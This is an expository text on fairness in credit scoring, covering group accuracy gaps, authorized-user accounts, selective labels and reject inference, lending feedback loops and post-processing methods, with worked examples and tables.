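Blattner and Nelson conclude that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix the problem. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) disagree in *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity*. They combined a neural network with decision trees and trained the model on Experian files from a random sample of a million households. It used 79 credit-report features to predict 90-day delinquencies over the next two years. They compared its ranking of borrowers with that of a widely used credit score.

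The model identified lower-risk borrowers among those the score rated subprime. Of all subprime borrowers, 44% defaulted. Among those the model moved up to near prime, 17% defaulted, compared with 48% of those it left in subprime.

The table compares AUCs from the two studies. The last column gives the gap between low-income applicants or borrowers and the rest.

| | Non-minority | Minority | Minority gap | Low-income gap |
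|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blattner and Nelson: VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| Blattner and Nelson: XGBoost | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy: credit score | 0.864 | 0.802 | 0.062 | 0.132 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy: their model | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.029 | 0.053 |

Both studies find that a better model improves accuracy for minority borrowers. In Blattner and Nelson's data, XGBoost ranks minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranks everyone else. But the accuracy gap between the groups hardly narrows in their study, while it falls by more than half in Albanesi and Vamossy's.

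Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the improvement to low-quality files. They calculated how much a group's AUC would rise if long, varied credit histories were as common in that group as in the rest of the population. For people under 30, it would rise by 0.040 with the credit score but by only 0.014 with their model. For minority borrowers, the increases would be 0.019 and 0.004. Thin files therefore seem to reduce the model's accuracy much less than the score's.

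The studies' results may differ because they cover different people. Blattner and Nelson studied only mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file, including many people who would never apply for a mortgage. Albanesi and Vamossy's default measure also includes people who are already behind. About 18% of their sample is in default at any time, and 85% of those are still in default three months later, so a model can do well by recognizing that people who are behind usually stay behind. Low-income borrowers are more often behind, which may explain part of the model's large gain for them.

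The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on income. Albanesi and Vamossy had no data on race for most of their sample, so they counted people as minority if they lived in a ZIP code where more than half of residents were Black or Hispanic. Under the model, minority borrowers who did not default rose by about 2 percentiles, or 11 credit score points, relative to other borrowers. In a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers with recorded race, minority borrowers fell by about 1 percentile relative to others, even if they did not default. Albanesi and Vamossy also discuss a mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, which found that a more flexible model was more accurate for every group but lowered the standing of Black and Hispanic borrowers relative to White and Asian ones.

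Better models probably help reliable people with thin files, so Blattner and Nelson's claim is too strong if it means that technology cannot help. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that, among mortgage applicants, better models leave most of the gap in accuracy in place. A model also cannot use information that is missing from the file, so no algorithm trained on Ana's credit report could learn that she always pays her rent on time. Commercial scores may face constraints that research models do not, such as having to be easy to explain, so a lender might not achieve the full gains that Albanesi and Vamossy report.

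### Features that reflect family or group

Some features are precise but partly measure something other than the borrower's own habits. The clearest case is the authorized-user account, which usually appears on both the cardholder's file and the authorized user's, although the cardholder is responsible for the debt.

Suppose another borrower, Ben, is also 27. When he was 18, his mother added him to a card she had held for 15 years and always paid on time. Ben has never made a payment on it, but his file shows a long account with no missed payments, so his score counts his mother's habits as his own. Ana's parents have no credit card, so they could not add her to one.

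Bakker and colleagues estimate that authorized-user accounts explain at most 12% of the Black–White gap in credit scores, 19% of the gap between people from richer and poorer families, and 10% of the variation between hometowns. These are upper limits because people with authorized-user accounts also tend to have fewer late payments of their own, and the estimates attribute some of that difference to the accounts. Late payments explain a further 65% of the Black–White gap. Removing authorized-user accounts from scores would therefore leave most of that gap in place.

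Excluding parents' accounts from their children's credit scores could also make the scores less accurate. Bakker and colleagues found that parents' credit scores alone account for about a third of the gaps in delinquency by race, class and hometown, so a parent's record probably helps predict a child's. A lender that includes these accounts may predict better on average, but will also rate Ben above Ana even if they are equally likely to repay.

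Some credit score features depend on wealth or age. Albanesi and Vamossy report that 95% of people in the bottom fifth by income have no mortgage, compared with 61% of everyone else. Scoring companies say that length of credit history accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, and the mix of account types for 10%. In Albanesi and Vamossy's model, the figures are 8% and 5%. The two sets of figures come from different methods, but they suggest that scores may give these features more weight than their link to default justifies.

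A feature can also reveal group membership. Suppose that a lender can infer a person's group and knows that its average quality is $\mu$. The best estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta=\frac{s+v\mu}{1+v},$$

so the noisier the signal, the more the estimate depends on the group's average. Take a group with an average quality of −0.5 and a member whose true quality is +1. The average estimate for that person is 0.70 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.18 when it is 1.1. A person with a thin file therefore pays more for belonging to a group with a low average.

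Little evidence suggests that American credit scores infer race in this way, and the Federal Reserve Board's single-race test is evidence against it. Blattner and Nelson found that machine-learning models could distinguish minority and low-income applicants from others better than a simple logit model, but this barely changed the gap in accuracy. The risk may grow as lenders adopt more complex models with more data.

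Hiding group membership from a model does not remove a group's advantage. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes a lending model that uses only financial features, not education. It approved highly educated applicants more often than less educated ones, both among those who would repay and among those who would not. Educated applicants tend to have stronger finances on paper. Among applicants who repay, the less educated more often have strengths that the features do not capture, such as careful budgeting, so the model rejects them more often.

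## Rejected applicants and missing outcomes

A car lender turned Ana down, so it will never learn that she would have made every payment. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the lender's decisions determine which outcomes it can see.

In the notation used so far, the lender knows the features $X$ and its decision $D$ for every applicant, but the outcome only for those it approved:

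$$Y=\begin{cases}Y^* & \text{if } D=1\\ \text{missing} & \text{if } D=0\end{cases}$$

The formula leaves out recording errors to isolate the effect of missing outcomes. Missing outcomes affect a lender's own models more than bureau scores. Ana still has a credit card, so a bureau can label her, but her lender has no evidence of how she handles a car loan.

### Fairness among the approved

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 72 in each group would repay.

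| | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Rejected, would repay | Rejected, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Group B | 36 | 4 | 36 | 24 |

The lender sees only the first two columns of outcomes. In both groups, 10% of borrowers default, so 90% of approvals are correct. Among all applicants, though, the lender makes the correct decision for 76% of group A and 60% of group B.

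Missing outcomes are a bigger problem for the equal opportunity test. The lender sees repayment only for approved applicants, so the approval rate among known repayers is always 100%. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap measured this way is zero whatever the lender does. In this example, the lender actually approves 75% of the applicants in A who would repay and 50% of those in B. Demographic parity avoids the problem because application records are enough to show that the lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B.

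The lender could use a model to guess the missing outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 45% of rejected applicants in each group would repay. That is correct for A, where 18 of 40 would repay, but too low for B, where the model predicts 27 of 60 and the true number is 36. The lender would then estimate that it approves 75% of repayers in A and 57% in B, a gap of 18 points instead of the true gap of 25.

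It would also wrongly conclude that people in B are less likely to repay. Let $r_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the lender rejects, and $\varepsilon_g$ the average error of the guesses for those people. Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{estimated gap in repayment}=\text{true gap}+(r_B\,\varepsilon_B-r_A\,\varepsilon_A).$$

Here the true gap is zero, $r_B$ is 0.6 and $\varepsilon_B$ is −0.15, so B appears 9 points less likely to repay. The formula also shows that a lender's model trained to shrink the measured gap could do so by changing the errors in the guesses, without changing the true gap.

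### How lenders guess the missing outcomes

Methods for guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved are called reject inference. Whether they work depends mostly on why the lender rejected people. The convenient case is called "missing at random", which means that among applicants with the same recorded features, those who would repay were no more likely to be approved than those who would not:

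$$P(D=1\mid X,Y^*)=P(D=1\mid X).$$

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this holds if a lender always follows the same scorecard or has documented every change to it. It fails if staff overrule the scorecard because of something missing from the data, such as a court judgment over a debt. It can also fail if an old scorecard used features that the lender is no longer allowed to use. Lenders usually can't tell whether it holds, because the evidence would be in the facts they didn't record.

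Take 100 applicants with identical recorded features. The lender approved 20 of them, and 4 of those defaulted.

Reweighting makes each approved applicant stand in for similar people whom the lender rejected. The weight is proportional to $1/P(D=1\mid X)$, so each of the 20 approved applicants counts as five people, and the lender estimates that 20 of the 100 would default. This method requires outcomes to be missing at random and some approvals for every kind of applicant. If a lender approves nobody with a score below 620, it has no repayment outcomes to reweight for applicants below that score.

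Extrapolation fits a model to the approved applicants and uses it to predict whether the rejected applicants would have defaulted. In this example, it predicts 16 defaults among the 80 rejected applicants. It also assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that the pattern among approved applicants continues into parts of the data where the lender approved few people or none. If both assumptions hold, a logit model trained on approved applicants alone needs no correction, and adding the predicted outcomes does not improve it. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, criticize "blind extrapolation" and assign outcomes only to the rejected applicants who most resemble people already in the data.

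A variant called parceling treats rejected applicants as riskier than approved ones with the same score. A lender that assumes they are twice as risky would predict 32 defaults among the 80. This can work even when outcomes are not missing at random, but only if the lender picks the right multiplier, which it cannot estimate from its own data.

In self-labeling, the lender trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to predict outcomes for the rejected ones, adds the most confident predictions to the training data as if they were real outcomes, and repeats the process with the larger data set. This relies on the confident predictions being mostly correct; otherwise, the model trains on its own mistakes. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) proposes different kinds of training for the labeling rounds and the final score.

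A more cautious lender can report a range of default rates. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assumes a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same features. If the odds of default among the 80 rejected applicants are between half and twice the odds among the approved, their default rate is between 11% and 33%, which means 9 to 27 defaults. Narrowing this range requires a stronger assumption or some of the missing outcomes, because collecting more data under the same lending rule would not help.

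Researchers disagree about whether reject inference is worthwhile. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some think any benefit is due to chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate gains. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues compared the usual methods in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (2021), using simulated data and data from a large European consumer lender, and found that no method was consistently the best.

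### A German bank's missing outcomes

A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 defaulted. In 2013, a team that included Michael Bücker used these data to correct for the rejected applicants' missing outcomes without assuming that they were missing at random. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reproduces the team's results almost exactly and argues that the data could not support the correction.

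The method needs a "shadow variable", a characteristic that helps predict repayment but plays no part in the bank's decision among people with the same outcome and the same other characteristics. Researchers can use it to measure how selective the bank was, because if people with different values of the variable repay at different rates, any difference in their approval rates can come only from the bank's ability to pick out good payers.

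The 2013 team chose the number of months at the current address, which hardly affected the bank's decisions but hardly predicted repayment either. The test statistic for its link to default was 0.33, far below the minimum of 10 that Bücker uses for a usable variable. In the original estimate, the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for people who would repay as for otherwise identical people who would not. Bücker's 95% range for that number runs from 1.6 to about 630,000. At the low end, the bank could barely tell good payers from bad ones, and at the high end, it almost never made a mistake. Bücker cautions that even this range may not have exactly 95% coverage.

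None of the other 12 characteristics would have worked, because only the credit bureau score predicted repayment well enough, and it was also among the characteristics that mattered most to the bank's decisions. Bücker then looked at 1.8 million applications from 2014 to Lending Club, an American online lender, and found no usable variable there either. The lowest score Lending Club funded was 662, and 66% of the applicants it declined scored below that, so most of them have no similar borrower to compare with.

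Bücker proves that this is no coincidence. A bank builds a scorecard to predict default, so the scorecard will use any characteristic that helps, and that characteristic will affect who gets a loan. An exception is a characteristic whose relationship to default the scorecard cannot represent. For example, default might be most common at very low and very high values, while the scorecard can only raise the score or only lower it as the value increases. In Bücker's simulations, a characteristic that the scorecard captured only partly was no more useful than one it captured fully.

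The bank also accepted very few new customers, only 6.5% of them (about 250 of 3,872), compared with 63.4% of existing customers. With reweighting, a single borrower can count as 307 applicants, and the 4,000 accepted applications carry about as much information as a random sample of 342. Leaving out new customers makes the weights less extreme, but it excludes the people whose outcomes the bank most needed to predict.

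An analyst who can't estimate how selective the bank was can still ask how much selectivity would overturn the scorecard. Bücker did this for existing customers. Among approved borrowers, nine of the scorecard's weights were statistically significant. If people who would repay were up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as people with the same record who would not, only one of those weights, the penalty for being in the bureau's worst class, is certain to keep its sign at the 95% level.

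### Tests of reject inference

Most studies test reject inference on approved applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues show that this can give misleading results. They had a rare sample of loans that an online lender had granted at random, so they could compare models on the full range of people who apply. Their version of self-labeling predicted better than the methods they compared it with, but they conclude that reject inference has only modest potential.

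Kozodoi and colleagues got more from changing how the lender evaluates a model. Approved applicants are the ones an earlier model rated safest, so testing a new model only on them makes it look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues give each rejected applicant a prior probability of default, simulate an outcome from it, and measure the model's performance on all applicants. They repeat this many times and average the results. They estimate that a lender using this method to decide how many people to approve would make about 8% more profit. The method still depends on the prior, so Bücker's problem still applies. Errors in the prior may matter less here, though, because the lender needs only a few totals from it, not a label for each person.

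The accuracy measure a lender chooses can also hide the effects of reject inference. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which presents a version of Ribeiro and Raimundo's method, reports a trade-off between standard accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference.

In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) studied what happens when a lender keeps retraining its model on the people it approved. Their earlier paper, *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), describes how to simulate this. They start with a data set in which every outcome is known and train a model on a random sample. In each round, new applicants arrive, the model approves some of them, and they add only those people's outcomes to the training data before retraining it.

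In the 2026 study, accuracy rose over the rounds while recall, the share of defaulters the models identified, fell sharply. This can happen because most people repay. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default. A model that rejects 120 people, including 50 defaulters, is right about 88% of applicants. One that rejects 10 people, including 8 defaulters, is right about 91% of applicants but misses 92 defaulters. The pattern held for two machine-learning methods and three data sets, and the reject inference methods that Scarone and Baeza-Yates tested did not prevent it.

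The 2025 paper reported the opposite. Accuracy fell slightly while recall and precision rose, so the direction of the drift probably depends on how researchers set up the simulation. In both papers, performance seemed to improve on the standard measures while the selection problem got worse.

### Approving some applicants to learn more

Instead of guessing, a lender can approve a few of the people it would normally reject and see whether they repay. In the experiments by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to tell how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Accuracy was highest with no such approvals, so a lender that judged the policy by accuracy would not try it.

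A lender that rejects 4,000 people a year would make 80 to 200 extra loans by approving 2% to 5% of them. If 30% of these borrowers defaulted, the lender would know the default rate among rejected applicants to within about 10 percentage points with 80 loans and 6 with 200. That is enough to detect a badly wrong model, but comparing groups takes more loans. With 100 loans in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference in default rates is about 13 points.

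Choosing which missing outcomes to recover could make each one more informative. In Mansouri's experiments, which hid known repayment outcomes, recovering a carefully chosen set of about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%. The experiments assume that the outcomes exist and someone can look them up, as Blattner and Nelson did with mortgage applicants' other debts. A lender that has to make the loan to learn the outcome also bears any losses.

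Experimental loans can also harm borrowers, because a default can stay on their records for years. The policy is easier to defend for a $500 credit limit than for a mortgage, and for applicants just below the cutoff than for those far below it. But lending only to applicants near the cutoff doesn't show whether those far below it would repay.

### Fairer models that are equally accurate

Several models can have about the same overall accuracy and still treat groups differently. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, turn this into a search. They start with a benchmark, such as the model a bank already uses, and set how much accuracy they are willing to lose. Among all the models $f$ that are accurate enough, they look for the one with the smallest gap between groups:

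$$\min_f\ |\text{disparity}(f)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}(f)\le(1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\text{benchmark}).$$

With $\delta=0.01$, for example, a model qualifies if its average error is at most 1% larger than the benchmark's. Setting a limit on error suits lenders, who may not know how large a gap between groups is acceptable but usually know how much extra default they can afford. It could also help regulators, since American law lets a lender defend a practice that harms a protected group by showing that the practice is a business necessity. That defense is weak if an equally accurate model does less harm.

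Coston and colleagues measure both the loss and the gap over all applicants, using extrapolation to fill in the missing outcomes. They found that this could give smaller gaps than reweighting. On credit data with selective labels, the search produced a model with a smaller gap than the benchmark. This is the most encouraging of the tests because it reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy. But the method assumes that outcomes are missing at random. If the bank's staff used information that isn't in the data, the search could choose a model that only appears accurate and fair.

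Auditors can sometimes do without that assumption. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider a regulator who judges accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity. They give a criterion for whether any pattern of missing outcomes could justify the current rule. If none could, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, regardless of which rejected applicants would have repaid. In other cases, the regulator learns only a range of possible values. Their draft is theoretical and has no results from real lenders yet.

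### How refusals shape later data

Refusing an applicant with a short credit file keeps the file short and also affects the next model's training data. If lenders refuse many people like Ana, that data will include few people with short files who repaid. The people most likely to be missing are those the previous model rated too low, because they were refused the loans whose repayment would have shown the mistake.

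Credit scores change slowly. Bakker and colleagues find that the gap between people in the second and fourth fifths of the score distribution was 134 points in 2008 and still 122 points in 2020. A feedback loop, in which low scores lead to refusals that keep scores low, could explain this pattern, but so could people's habits or incomes, which also change slowly.

Much of the research on this kind of feedback starts with Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They asked whether a fairness rule helps the group it is meant to protect once loans change people's scores. In their model, a person with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. Repayment raises the score by $c_+$ points, and default changes it by $c_-$, a negative number. The expected change for a borrower is

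$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)+c_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

and the change in a group's average score is

$$\Delta\mu=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau(x)$ is the share of those people whom the lender approves. People who don't get a loan keep the same score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above 75%. The lender earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $900 on a default, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 90%. In group A, 80% of people have a 95% chance of repaying and 20% have an 80% chance. In group B, 20% have a 95% chance, 30% have an 80% chance and 50% have a 50% chance. Group A is 20 times as large as group B.

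| Lending rule | Share of B approved | Average change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lender maximizes profit | 20% | +8 |
| Lender approves everyone in B who gains on average | 50% | +11 |
| Equal opportunity | 76% | −2 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | −4 |

Both fairness rules lead the lender to make loans that borrowers in B are likely to default on, and B's average score falls. Liu and colleagues call this active harm. If the lender approved between 56% and 72% of B, the group's average score would rise, but by less than it does under the profit-maximizing rule. They call this smaller gain relative harm.

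Liu and colleagues prove that each of the fairness rules can cause a group's average score to rise, stay the same or fall, and that in some settings demographic parity causes a decline while equal opportunity does not. Under a mild assumption, a lender that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average, but it can still widen the gap between groups. In the example, the profit-maximizing rule raises A's average by 32 points and B's by 8, so the gap grows by 24 points.

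They show that if the lender underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, fairness rules lower the group's average score in fewer situations. Suppose the lender believes that half of B has a 50% chance of repaying, but the true figure is 80%. Approving 80% of B would then raise the group's average score by 14 points instead of lowering it by 4. Whether equal approval rates help or harm therefore depends on how accurate the records are, which the lender cannot learn from the records alone.

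The model assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, regardless of group. VantageScore 4.0 doesn't meet that condition for recorded delinquencies, so if the records are right, the model would overstate how much extra loans help Black borrowers. The model also leaves out most of the effect of a refusal on a thin file, though Liu and colleagues note that a modified version could include a direct effect of refusal. As an alternative to fairness rules, they suggest choosing the cutoff that raises a group's scores most while limiting the lender's loss of profit. In the example, that would mean approving up to 50% of B.

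### Later work on long-term fairness

Liu and colleagues assume that the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, the lender must estimate it from the people it approved, while its decisions keep changing who applies and with what features. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for two of the three fairness measures they study, the true gap is within a chosen limit if the estimated gap and the part of it due to prediction error are each within half that limit. Equal opportunity needs stricter conditions. The lender can't observe the prediction error for rejected applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues bound it by reweighting data on everyone approved in earlier rounds.

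They built this bound into a training method that rewards the lender for sometimes approving people it is unsure about. In partly simulated environments, the method came close in fairness and performance to one that had access to every outcome. Like most reject inference, it assumes that decisions depend only on recorded information. It also lets the lender use group membership when deciding, which American lenders generally cannot do.

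Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy turns out better for the lender too. The lender chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and picks the approval cutoffs that minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{lender's loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness}.$$

On past data, a larger $\lambda$ costs the lender money. But the lender's loans also change the population it will lend to later. At the break-even point, an extra loan costs nothing on average today, and the lender gains later if the loan tends to leave the borrower a better customer than a refusal would. In the example above, a borrower at the 90% break-even point gains 30 points on average from a loan, so later gains could cover the losses from lending a little below that point.

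The result is simplest when the lender measures unfairness by the worse-off group's losses, because this never lowers anyone's approval rate. If the lender instead tries to equalize the groups' losses, it may approve fewer people in the better-off group, and its gain from the worse-off group must then outweigh what it loses on the better-off group. On FICO data, policies with a small weight on fairness did worse than fairer ones when rejected applicants cost the lender nothing.

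A lender that judges itself by how many of its decisions are correct can appear to improve while borrowers become worse off. This can happen when some people's chances of repaying fall, which makes them easier to classify.

All these results depend on how much a loan raises or lowers a borrower's score compared with a refusal. A lender could begin to measure this by linking its past decisions to credit bureau files and comparing the later scores of applicants just above and just below its cutoff, since their records were nearly the same when they applied.

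## How post-processing changes decisions

A lender can meet a fairness criterion by keeping an existing credit score and changing the decisions based on it, for example by setting a lower cutoff for one group. Researchers call this post-processing. It costs little, and a lender can do it without knowing the secret formula behind the score. But it does not correct errors in the credit files, and whether it helps people with faulty records depends on where those errors occur.

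### A cutoff for each group

The best-known method comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as criteria. The lender needs a finished score $S$ and past data on people's scores, recorded outcomes and groups. For each group $g$ and each possible cutoff $c$, it works out what share of recorded delinquents and what share of recorded repayers it would approve:

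$$f_g(c)=P(S\ge c\mid Y=0,G=g),\qquad t_g(c)=P(S\ge c\mid Y=1,G=g).$$

Plotting $t_g$ against $f_g$ for every cutoff gives the group's error-rate curve, or ROC curve. At one end the lender approves nobody, and at the other it approves everyone. The AUC is the area under this curve.

The lender then looks for the most profitable decisions that meet the criterion. If a repaid loan earns $w$ and a default costs $\ell$, a group with $n_g$ applicants, of whom a share $\mu_g$ repays, brings in

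$$n_g\left[\mu_g\,w\,t_g-(1-\mu_g)\,\ell\,f_g\right].$$

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate $t$ in every group. For each value of $t$ it tries, the lender finds the cutoff in each group that produces that rate and adds up the profits across groups. It then chooses the $t$ with the highest total profit. The resulting cutoffs usually differ between groups.

Equalized odds requires the same $f$ as well, so both groups have to be at the same point on the plot. If their curves don't cross, no pair of cutoffs can achieve this, and the lender has to decide some cases by chance. Suppose a cutoff of 640 approves 70% of a group's repayers and 20% of its delinquents, while a cutoff of 600 approves 90% and 50%. If the lender approves everyone above 640 and flips a coin for people between 600 and 640, it approves 80% of repayers and 35% of delinquents, but two people in the same group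 with the same score can get different decisions.

A lender can reach points below a group's ROC curve by randomizing some decisions, but it can't reach points above the curve. Equalized odds requires the same error rates for every group, so the group with the least accurate scores limits how accurate decisions can be for everyone. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores rank minority mortgage applicants less accurately than other applicants, so equalized odds would probably require lenders to make worse decisions about those other applicants.

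Hardt and colleagues prove that if a lender's score is already the best possible prediction from the features and the group, adjusting its decisions afterwards does as well as any retrained model that meets the fairness criterion. If the score is close to the best, so are the adjusted decisions. In both cases, "best" means best at predicting the recorded label.

Hardt and colleagues also describe a limitation of the method, using two hypothetical worlds. In one, a score uses something like the language people speak at home, which reveals their group but has no other connection to repayment. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which determines repayment but differs between groups. Most people would call only the first score profiling, but scores, outcomes and groups have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test based only on those three things therefore gives the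 same result in both, and the method would make the same correction.

A lender that changes its general lending standards also has to recalculate its group cutoffs. Atif and Giudici (2026) point out in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that the same score can look more or less fair when the cutoff moves.

### The FICO case study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, the data used in the Federal Reserve Board's report. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

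The hypothetical lender breaks even when 18% of borrowers default by this definition, the default rate at a score of 620. Approving a defaulter therefore costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away a repayer. The table compares five lending rules by the share of the maximum possible profit the lender keeps.

| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
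| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people who would not. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores were most accurate for White people, and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would not default.

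These percentages illustrate the method but are poor estimates of what a real lender would lose. At a score of 620, about 18% of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2% of new loans defaulted. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account as the label because a higher default rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) argues that equal opportunity, which requires lenders to approve people who would repay at the same rate in every group, gives lenders a reason to collect better data. Under an ordinary cutoff, lenders turn away reliable borrowers in groups whose repayment the score predicts badly. Equal opportunity shifts more of the loss from poor predictions to the lender. The paper recommends post-processing only when better features and more data are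 unavailable, and warns that the recorded outcome may itself be biased.

### Post-processing when the records are wrong

In the earlier example of two identical groups, A and B each have 800 people who would repay and 200 who would default, but the recorded outcome is biased because 80 of B's repayers have a false delinquency on file. If the lender approves everyone in the high band, it approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in each group. These are the right decisions for a lender that can afford the high band's true default rate of 5.9%.

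In the original version, the false entries are spread evenly, so a tenth of B's repayers in each band have one. Equal opportunity already holds on these records, so enforcing it changes no decisions. Equalized odds fails because the lender approves 37% of recorded defaulters in B and 20% in A.

The lender cannot fix this by changing B's cutoff, because B's recorded curve lies below A's. Unless it approves everyone or nobody, it has to make worse decisions about A. To keep approving 80% of repayers, it would turn away 39 of the 680 people in A's high band at random and approve 73 of the 320 in A's low band. It would still approve 640 repayers in A, but it would approve 74 defaulters instead of 40, and nobody in B would benefit.

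Equal opportunity is more useful if the lender treats the false entries as accurate. Suppose it judges each group separately and approves a band only if the recorded default rate is under 10%. B's high band has a recorded rate of 15.3%, so the lender rejects everyone in B. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of recorded repayers in both groups, so if it keeps lending to A's high band, it must approve B's high band too. This restores the right decisions because the false entries fall on B's repayers at random, so those still recorded as repayers are typical of all B's repayers.

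The lender could also satisfy equal opportunity by lending to nobody. The recorded default rate for the two high bands combined is 10.6%, so a lender that trusted its records would expect to lose money and might stop lending to both groups. If B were half the size of A, the combined rate would be 9.0% and the lender would keep lending. The incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe therefore depends on the lender staying in the market.

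Now suppose that all 80 false entries are in B's low band. The high band's records are correct, so even a lender that judges each group separately approves that band in both groups and gets every decision right. But according to the records, it approves 640 of B's 720 repayers, or 89%, against 80% in A, so an auditor would conclude that the lender favors B.

To equalize the rates, the lender could approve fewer people in B or more in A. If it earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default, rejecting a tenth of B's high band costs it about $2,800. Approving enough of A's low band would cost about $57,000, because half of those borrowers default, so the lender will reject people in B. The correction then creates the kind of unfairness it was meant to remove, because the lender approves 72% of the people in B who would really repay, compared with 80% in A.

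The table gives the true results of each criterion when the lender starts by approving the high band and applies the criterion to the records.

| False entries in B | Criterion | A: repayers approved | A: defaulters approved | B: repayers approved | B: defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Equal opportunity | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Spread evenly | Equalized odds | 80% | 37% | 80% | 20% |
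| All in the low band | Equal opportunity | 80% | 20% | 72% | 18% |
| All in the low band | Equalized odds | 80% | 20% | 73% | 25% |
| Either | Demographic parity | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Demographic parity changes nothing in either case. The lender approves 68% of each group, and false delinquencies don't affect that share. This is an advantage only because the groups are identical by construction. If B really had more defaulters, demographic parity could make the lender approve people who are likely to default, as in the simulations by Liu and colleagues.

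The second pattern of errors may be more realistic. People like Ana, who move often, probably had mistakes on their files both before and after the lender scored them. The earlier mistakes lower their scores, so the later ones would tend to affect people in the low band, though no one seems to have measured this.

Group cutoffs are also limited because they treat everyone in a group with the same score alike, apart from any randomization. Ana's score is 598, but it would be 655 without the errors on her file. If her lender lowered the cutoff for her group from 620 to 595, she would get the car loan, but so would everyone in the group with an accurate score of 598. The next lender would also find the same errors on her file.

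### Tests on real loans

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, compared eight fairness methods on seven loan data sets with 1,000 to about 307,500 applicants each, including the German and Taiwanese ones described earlier. They combined each method that works before or after training with four kinds of model, and measured the profit per euro lent. The protected group was applicants under 25, so the results may not carry over to race.

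The researchers also tested two kinds of post-processing besides the method of Hardt and colleagues. Reject-option classification changes decisions only within a band around the cutoff, where the lender approves applicants from the disadvantaged group and rejects those from the other group. Platt scaling fits a separate curve for each group so that scores are calibrated in both. The table gives the average change compared with a model that has no fairness adjustment. The error-rate gap combines the gaps between age groups in approval rates among repayers and among defaulters. The last two rows show methods that change how the model is trained, rather than post-processing. Reweighing changes how much each past applicant counts in training, and the prejudice remover penalizes the model during training if its predictions depend on age group.

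| Method | Change in profit | Change in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reject-option classification | −31% | −75% |
| Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds | −60% | +11% |
| Platt scaling | −27% | +108% |
| Reweighing | −23% | −61% |
| Prejudice remover | −4% | −9% |

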